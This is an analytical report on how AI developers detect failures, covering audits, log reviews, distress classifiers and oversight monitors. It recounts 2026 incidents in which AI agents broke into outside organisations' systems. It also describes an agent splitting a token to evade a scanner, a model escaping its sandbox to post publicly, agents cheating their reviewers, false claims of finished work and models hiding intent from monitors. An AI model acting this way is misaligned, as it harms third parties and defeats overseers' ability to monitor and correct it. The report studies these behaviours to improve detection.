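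Randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance, were the most rigorous studies but tested some of the oldest models. Their median lag was 21 months, compared with 3 months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of model rather than the time trials take. They found that 62% of the trials had tested a discontinued family of models, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials lagged no more than other designs, though this comparison included only 22 trials.

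Their method may hide the effect of a trial's length. If a study named a family such as GPT-4, they assumed it tested the latest version available at publication. A trial that gave people GPT-4 in 2023 and was published two years later would therefore appear nearly up to date. A slow trial of GPT-3.5 would be treated as if its researchers had chosen a discontinued model, even if GPT-3.5 was current when the trial began. The data show that trials with long lags mostly involve discontinued models, but they don't rule out that shorter trials would help.

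Neither study retested old faults on newer models, so a result about an old model might still describe a current problem. The studies also did not record when developers learned of the results. Some researchers may write to the company months before they publish, and others never do.

An audit can be much faster. Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health two days after it launched on 7 January 2026, finished two days later and published on 23 February, 47 days after the launch. None of the faults in Anthropic's two postmortems lasted that long. A fault that lasts a month or less will usually be gone before an audit of it is published.

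### Whether companies respond

The best evidence that audits change products comes from tests of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested such software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii for their study *Gender Shades*. All three systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, points out that the gaps were larger when the researchers considered sex and skin type together than when they considered either alone. A developer who compared only men with women would have underestimated the problem.

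Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing*, published in 2019. The gap below is the highest group error rate minus the lowest.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) | Days from notice to new version |
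|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 189 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |

The audit took longer than the repairs. The companies received notice about seven months after the tests, and all three released a new version within about six months of that notice.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that naming companies made a difference, but nobody had tested these two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit influenced them.

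A company's own account of how well it fixed a problem can be too favourable. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women when it replicated the test, but the follow-up measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the photographs that its software classified with at least 99% confidence.

A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), used different test images. By then Amazon had also been publicly audited and had released a new version. Amazon's gap in guessing sex was 0.50 points and Microsoft's was 0.25, compared with 19.10 for Clarifai. Amazon's improvement strengthens the case that public audits work. However, large gaps remained on other tasks, and the researchers suggest that companies may fix only the task they were publicly criticized for.

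That problem could be worse for language models, because people use them for far more tasks. For example, OpenAI could train ChatGPT Health to answer the published asthma prompts correctly without improving its judgement of other emergencies. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some cases secret for a later test, as Raji and Buolamwini did with their photographs. Nobody seems to have published a comparable before-and-after study of a chatbot.

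### What auditors cannot see

Auditors can't see how people use a product. Ramaswamy and colleagues couldn't tell how many people ask ChatGPT Health about asthma attacks, or how many follow its advice, so their 52% figure can't be used to estimate harm. OpenAI could count such conversations in its logs, as Anthropic's researchers counted potentially disempowering conversations with Claude.

Some researchers can't access the product they want to test. ChatGPT Health was not available in the region where Fraile Navarro and colleagues worked, so they tested other models through the programming interfaces that software developers use. These interfaces make it easy to run thousands of tests, but they may leave out the instructions, filters and crisis banners that the company adds to its consumer product. Automated testing of the consumer product would cover these features but may break the terms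 of service, unless the company has promised researchers legal protection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health over three days, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and acknowledge that its behaviour may change with updates. If someone repeats the test and gets better answers, OpenAI may have fixed the fault on purpose, replaced the model for other reasons or trained on the published cases.

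Cost and convenience also affect which failures audits find. Single prompts with an agreed right answer are cheap to run and easy to score. Months of conversation with a lonely teenager would be expensive to run and hard to score, and researchers can't ethically recreate them with a real child. They could simulate the teenager with software, but then they would need evidence that the simulation behaves like a real teenager.

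## Log reviews and reports from outside victims

Log reviews use the developer's records of millions of real conversations, which academic auditors lack. Nobody has to notice or report a fault first, so a review can find users who never complain, such as the man in Utah whose mother wrote to the FTC about his delusions.

### Random samples and classifiers

The simplest review is to read conversations picked at random, which avoids the selection bias of ratings and complaints. But a random sample contains few examples of a rare failure. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of false beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude. Someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 53% chance of seeing at least one such case. If a reader finds no cases in 1,000, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which is 30,000 conversations a day on a service with ten million a day.

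Developers therefore also use classifiers, programs that label each conversation by whether it fits a category, such as fraud. A classifier can check every conversation, but only for categories somebody has defined. In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching for psychological distress, so they could not learn from their searches how often ChatGPT was encouraging delusions.

### How Clio groups conversations

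*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns its staff had not thought to look for. A Claude model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Other software groups descriptions with similar meanings. Claude then gives each group a title and a summary, and the system arranges thousands of groups under broader headings. Staff can browse the result without opening a conversation. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

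To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but not that it can find failures. It will probably group a conversation in which Claude gives subtly wrong tax advice with one in which the advice is right.

Clio is better at finding misuse that involves many accounts. In one case it found a large group of conversations, from many accounts, that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of them broke Anthropic's rules individually, so a classifier that judged them one at a time would have had no basis for flagging them. Anthropic investigated the accounts, found that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 launch of a model that could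 operate a computer, because it could not predict all the ways people might misuse the model.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so this check would not reveal a problem that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

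Anthropic's researchers later used privacy-preserving software in their study of disempowering conversations, where they had first defined what to look for.

### What log reviews leave out

Protecting privacy makes rare failures harder to find. In ordinary use, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, because a small group might identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's results, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. Anthropic drops this limit for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

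Log reviews omit some traffic. The published Clio results cover individual users of Claude's website and exclude business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic also examines some traffic from companies that connect their own software to Claude, but it excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. Organisations with sensitive records have the most reason to want such a contract, so reviews may miss many mistakes in medical or legal work. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download receives no logs from people who run it on their own computers.

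Logs also end when the conversation does, so Clio can't show whether a user followed Claude's advice.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of three kinds of distress. The counts in the table are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society used to convert the first two percentages to numbers of people.

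| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

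OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real use. It calls the resulting estimates an initial analysis and warns that they may "change materially" as its methods improve. The post gives no sample size, margin of error or error rate for the detection system.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also disagreed about what a good answer looks like. They reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' answers and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. These figures measure agreement about ChatGPT's behaviour, but recognising mania in a user from a few typed messages is presumably no easier.

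For failures by ChatGPT itself, OpenAI reports only relative changes in real use. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable answers by 65% for psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the version of 15 August. With a 65% reduction, the share of undesirable answers could have fallen from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%, and OpenAI doesn't say which is closer. It gives absolute scores for artificial tests, such as 91% acceptable answers about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. But OpenAI chose difficult cases for those tests, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

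### How a small error rate swamps a rare category

In a footnote to its post, OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Let π be the true share of users in a category, s the share of those users whom the classifier flags, and f the share of all other users whom it flags by mistake. The total share flagged, F, is

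F = πs + (1 − π)f

and the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is πs / F. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the classifier finds 90% of them. The error rates below are invented.

| Other users flagged by mistake (f) | Correct flags | False flags | Total share flagged (F) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 1.06% | 6% |
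| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 0.07% | 86% |

At a 1% error rate, a developer who simply counted flags would overestimate the problem fifteenfold. A classifier can easily reach that rate among heavy users, even if it wrongly flags only one harmless message in 10,000. If its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 1% chance of a false flag that week.

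A developer who knows the error rates can correct the estimate by rearranging the formula:

π = (F − f) / (s − f)

In the middle row, this gives the true share, 0.07%. But if the developer believes f is 0.1% when it is really 0.15%, they would still estimate 0.07% from the same number of flags, when the true share would be only a fifth of that, 0.014%. To measure an f of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 380,000 unaffected users.

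Checking the flagged users takes much less work. By reading the conversations of 400 of them, a developer could estimate the precision to within about five percentage points. Multiplying the precision by F then gives the share of users whom the classifier flagged correctly, here 0.063%. This leaves out the 70 users in a million whom the classifier missed. They make up about one in 14,000 of the users without a flag, so finding even a few by random reading would take a very long time, and the developer can't easily learn how many cases were missed.

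False flags can also create the appearance of a trend. If users write more novels about madness and the false-positive rate f doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share flagged rises from 0.16% to 0.26%, even though no more people are ill. A classifier with 39% precision is still useful for finding cases, because a person can check each flag before anyone acts on it.

### People who have no rating button

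AI agents can harm people who have never used them. These people have no rating button or account with the developer, and they may not know that an AI system was involved. In 2026, agents that their developers were using for internal work broke into the systems of several organisations, so there was no customer using the agents who could complain.

The developers' logs contained what they needed to discover the break-ins. The table shows how long it took them.

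| Event | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July (two reached) |

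Of the five victims in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed the break-in on its own. The Australian government and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. Hugging Face is an AI company and probably better prepared than most. The table also can't include any break-in that both the victim and the developer missed.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. It reported the attack to the police and announced on 16 July that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent. At that point the company did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

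According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face four days later, on 20 July, after a security alert the previous day flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. The detection delay was therefore nine days from the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems.

But agents had first gained forbidden internet access on 26 May, which makes the delay 55 days. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 5 July another group at OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents caused an outage, but its leaders did not know about the messages that agents had been leaving for one another. They fixed what they had found and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to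 act on others. Evidence can evidently get lost between teams in the same company, as well as between users and a support desk.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records. The search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released on 23 November 2026. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government.

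Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay in emailing the agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and other reports put the delay at 84 days, counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. It was 83 days if both dates are given in the same country's time.

OpenAI emailed its warning to an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the responsible minister said it also received hoaxes. Staff saw the email after almost 36 hours, confirmed the security hole on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. In this case the developer was reporting the problem, and its report had to get through another organisation's triage. The portal had stayed online for 88 days after the break-in,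 and OpenAI had known for at least the last 34 of those days.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the investigation will also examine why the government's own systems failed. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

A victim may also want to keep an incident quiet. The released documents show that Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. California's and New York's AI laws set deadlines for telling the authorities but not for telling victims.

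### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and that staff had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for 85 to 114 days, almost entirely because nobody had looked. Google learned of Gemini's intrusions from a testing firm in July.

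Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July and had reached two by 30 July, when it published its account. An outside system had already detected part of one incident, in which a Claude model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour. The removal prevented further downloads, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review. An automatic check can detect harmful software without determining that an AI developer should be told.

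### The German wiki

Outsiders may also notice an agent's behaviour and deal with it themselves. Fortune (2026) describes agents that used a German wiki as a message board. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, as they might with any spam. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which was a clue to their origin but not proof, because anyone can choose such a name.

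Outside researchers later made the episode public. They found that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, and inferred that OpenAI had discovered its agents there and shut them down. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing suggests they are right. If so, OpenAI fixed the problem without announcing it.

### What the developers changed

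Before July 2026, OpenAI used software to read its models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It did not use the software in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now requires it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing, and whenever its more powerful Astra models use tools for any purpose.

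OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. A monitor usually does well on a case its designers have just studied, but the next incident may look different.

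Severe alerts now page researchers and security engineers. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI has also written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run, which addresses the failure to pass on what staff saw in May.

Because severe incidents are rare, false alerts can also outnumber real ones here. In a hypothetical case, a monitor checks a million runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 10,000. Staff would face 100 false alerts a day, or about four an hour, each with a 30-minute limit. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alerts, but it would also miss more real incidents.

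Monitors that read a model's reasoning also work only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring.

Anthropic's plans are less specific. It promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test records, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside testing firms more rigorously. It acknowledged that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped it find the problem sooner. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents.

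OpenAI also created a process for publishing incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported its first cases on 16 September. The Medicare break-in was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". This gives victims time to close a security hole before others learn of it, but the cases with outside victims, from which other developers could learn the most, may be published last.

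In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents (reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*). The count comes from the plaintiff and may include events much milder than a break-in. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem all major AI developers face.

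The same month, OpenAI signed agreements that give four outside organisations access to internal material, including its monitoring systems where an assessment requires it. METR will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. These assessors can test how much a monitor misses by giving it examples of bad behaviour that its designers have not seen, which is much quicker than searching millions of ordinary runs for rare cases.

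## Failures that none of the channels carries

Developers receive no reports of a fault, however serious, if people cannot see or do not notice it, do not trace it to the right AI system, or do not get a report through. Users who like an answer that harms them, for example, have no reason to complain. Other faults go unreported because the conditions that trigger them have not arisen yet. Developers can also miss failures because the tests and searches they use to look for them are faulty.

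### Errors that look right

People often ask a chatbot about things they cannot check, so a plausible wrong answer can leave them satisfied, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge.

Some evidence comes from tests where researchers already know the truth. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Ordinary tasks are usually possible, so the rates in real use are probably much lower. A programmer who runs the code may discover a false claim the same day, but someone who can't program and asked for a script to calculate holiday pay may never discover it.

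Few of these errors reach developers through the channels. Academic auditors find some by asking questions whose answers they have already worked out, and an expert user occasionally reports one. Others come to light late. A tax office may reject a return two years after a chatbot supplied a wrong figure, and by then the taxpayer may have forgotten where the figure came from.

### Harms that build up without an event

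Incident databases can list a copyright violation by an image generator trained on artists' work, but they have no way to record the slower harm that Li and colleagues describe, in which the same generator makes human artists' work less valuable.

An AI agent working alone can do something similar within hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to solve a problem but tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the evaluation system. A scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the attempt. The agent then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. A check of one action at a time could have approved every step. OpenAI has since built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence.

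A developer with complete logs can follow an agent for hours. But developers learn late about harm that builds up over months, usually after a death, a lawsuit or a hospital admission. If the harm never leads to such an event, they probably don't learn about it at all.

### Decisions about people who don't know AI was involved

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues include the case in their collection of incidents involving children. The incident became public because the police response was so dramatic. If the alarm had only led a guard to search the bag, the student might have thought the guard was picking on him.

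Jiao and colleagues note that a harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms, set up the system or could seek redress. The same is true of many adults when software rejects their job or loan applications. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, and even someone who suspects the software would need other people's results to show a pattern.

The company using the software is not much better able to detect these failures. An employer can see which applicants the software rejected, but not how well they would have done the job. Little evidence of these failures therefore reaches the developer, and most of it comes through auditors who get access to the system and lawyers who can demand documents.

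### Conditions that have not arisen yet

OpenAI tested the same long-running model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub. To follow the contest's instructions, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results publicly. The sandbox had presumably been weak all along, but earlier models had not revealed this because they gave up when they met the restriction.

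The earlier clean record was real, and statistics can show how much such a record is worth. Suppose that each use fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

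p ≈ 3/n

If ten million uses produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. A service with a billion uses a day could still have up to about 300 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about three billion uses without a failure.

A use counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the developer's checks detect a share s of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n uses without an alarm becomes 3/(s × n). With s at 10%, ten million uses without an alarm are consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day. If s is zero, as with an error that nobody can recognise, the absence of alarms sets no limit on the failure rate.

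The rule also applies only to the mix of conditions in those n uses. Suppose a model fails whenever it works unattended for a week, and one in ten million uses involves such a task. The model has a 37% chance of completing ten million uses without failing. If a new product then makes these tasks 1% of a billion daily uses, the model will fail ten million times a day. No channel carries such a fault before the condition arises, because no failure has happened yet.

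### Faults in the instruments

Anthropic staff used an AI agent to search the company's old cybersecurity tests. The search found three break-ins and missed a fourth. In August, while assembling files for the evaluators at METR, staff found other transcripts of runs with internet access that the search had not turned up. According to Anthropic, these included a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That break-in therefore went undetected for six to eight months, and readers of the July account would reasonably have thought there were only three incidents.

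Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the original three incidents to a misconfigured test environment, run by another company, that left the models connected to the internet.

A faulty test can also produce reassuring results. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute imagine an AI agent that writes a test for hidden aims and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. If the model then behaves well, the researchers record a good result.

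Users never see these tests, so they can't report that one is broken. The developer finds out only if its own staff or an outside evaluator checks the test.

### Safety claims that ordinary use can and cannot test

Developers rely on claims from safety researchers when they train and release models. Ordinary use tests some of these claims quickly. If a training change that researchers say reduces flattery actually increases it, users will soon notice. In April 2025, users noticed increased flattery in GPT-4o within three days, even though OpenAI's tests had been favourable. However, milder flattery remained until August.

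Suppose researchers claim their method would reveal a model that is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend and behaves well until it has a chance to act. Introspection adapters, a technique of roughly this kind described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, train a model to report behaviours it learned during earlier training.

A developer applies such a method to a new model, and the method raises no alarm. The model then behaves normally for a year. The table shows what the developer would see in each possible situation.

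| | The method works | The method does not work |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no hidden aim | No alarm, normal behaviour | No alarm, normal behaviour |
| The model has a hidden aim and is waiting | Alarm | No alarm, normal behaviour |

A developer who tests a model for hidden aims and gets no alarm learns little about whether the method works. There would be no alarm if the model had no hidden aim, whether or not the method worked, or if it had one and the method was useless. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden aim, and that a working method would find it 90% of the time. A working method then raises no alarm 99.1% of the time, and a useless one never raises an alarm. Someone who began by giving the method a 50% chance of working should give it 49.8% after seeing no alarm.

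Another year of normal behaviour would add little evidence that the model has no hidden aim. When failures are independent, each use without one lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, but here every use depends on whether this one model has a hidden aim. A model that hid its aim badly might reveal it, so a long period of normal behaviour is some evidence that the model has none, but no evidence that the method would have found one.

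### Which results users could expose

The difficulty grows when AI systems do the safety research, because they can produce far more claims than people can check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith divides alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved, such as how often a model flatters.
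- In "normal science", they run experiments, interpret the results and test new predictions.
- In conceptual research, such as an argument that a future system will be safe, they have no experiment to settle the question in time and must rely on thinking and arguing.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that researchers can test by experiment. He worries more about conceptual research, where experts often disagree for a long time and mistakes may do more harm. When researchers make a mistake while trying to improve a model's abilities, the training run fails and the company starts again, but after a mistake in the argument that a powerful model is safe, Carlsmith writes, "you might not get to 'try again'".

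Users cannot always test a claim that can be tested in a laboratory. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took ten kinds of failure and set five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to find better training methods for each. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on several benchmarks. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, learning from one another's results.

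For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. That comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

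Chen and colleagues measured all this with benchmarks and simulated conversations, which they describe as only proxies for how a model behaves in use. If the methods failed after a developer adopted them, different people would be able to notice.

| Failure that the method should reduce | Who could notice that it had not worked |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Users, within days if the flattery is blatant |
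| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | Users who check the source |
| Reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose) | Users who test the result |
| Jailbreaks | People who try to get forbidden answers |
| Prompt injection | Security researchers, and some victims |
| Privacy violation | The person whose information leaks, if they find out |
| Social bias | Auditors who compare many answers |
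| Concealing uncertainty | Researchers who compare confidence with accuracy over many answers |
| Power seeking | Staff who review logs, if it leaves a trace |
| Deception (saying what the model privately knows to be false) | Perhaps nobody: users may see that a statement is false, but not what the model knew |

Users could reliably expose only the first few, and they could not expose a failure to catch cheating by the AI agents doing the research. Chen and colleagues had a software monitor read the record of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the software that reviewed its proposals. The 2.4% excludes any cheating that the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

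They also concede that agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test, but someone would still have to find those first examples.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that training AI systems that do research on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook. They also think that even routine work, such as deciding which behaviours to test for, involves judgements that people can't easily check. Chen and colleagues reply that fixed benchmarks, chosen in advance, make their kind of research comparatively safe to automate. The two positions are compatible if developers treat a benchmark score as evidence only about performance on that benchmark. The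 danger is that developers will add up thousands of such scores and conclude that a model is safe.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI has long argued that it should release AI systems gradually and learn from their use, because no laboratory can anticipate everything. In an account of its early deployments, it described its approach to models such as GPT-3, which it began offering to developers in June 2020, as "continuous iteration". It later wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it releases systems to a "steadily broadening group of people".

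OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump, which would have left little to learn from weaker systems. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

Critics reply that gradual release helps only when faults appear early and the developer can undo them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that other sciences correct their mistakes by trying again, whereas an overconfident safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the error. OpenAI partly agrees, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

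Fortune (2025) reports an objection from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, that the post tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, a fault that produces no evidence would never block a release. The post originally called the caution behind withholding GPT-2 "disproportionate" to that model's apparent power, as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI has since softened the word to "outsized".

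Several cases support OpenAI. GPT-4o's flattery became apparent within days, and OpenAI could restore the old version. OpenAI had also limited the long-running model to internal use. When the model did things that earlier tests had not detected, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring access. It concluded that "we were able to find and address gaps before expanding access".

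Even in this success, OpenAI couldn't undo everything. It quickly closed the model's unauthorised GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it. The post did no harm because it only described a better way to train a small model, but a stolen password would have been just as hard to take back. Similarly, restoring an older version of ChatGPT did nothing for people who had already been to hospital, or died, after the chatbot encouraged their delusions.

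Other failures happened before any release, as in the break-ins of 2026, when the models were running in tests or in training. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the day its investigators connected its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access. This may have been true of internal use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests outside OpenAI's monitoring. Gradual release does not reduce the risks of developing and testing models internally, and in August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that these risks also grow as the models become more capable.

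Concealed aims are the hardest case for either side to settle. The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that, if progress is gradual, weaker models should conceal things badly before stronger ones do it well. The agent that split the authentication token fits this pattern, since it told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. But training away such behaviour may remove the visible signs without fixing the underlying fault. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained not to express bad intentions in its reasoning still cheated but hid it. Early failures are therefore a useful warning about concealment only if developers can tell whether a model has been fixed or has become better at hiding, which they can't learn from ordinary use.

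### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can create a hidden fault and see whether their method finds it, rather than wait for one to show. In January 2026 Anthropic tested whether its pre-release audits could catch models that it had trained to sabotage the company openly. According to the title of the resulting post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, they can. Carlsmith suggests doing the same with conceptual research by writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who miss the mistakes, and seeing whether AI help lets them do better.

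Planted faults can measure how well a method works when ordinary use can't test it. If an audit finds all of 20 planted faults, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 15%. Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80%, along with 12 real ones. If they find real faults equally often, there are about 15 real faults in total, and about three are still hidden. A developer can use the same procedure to measure s, the share of failures that its monitoring recognises.

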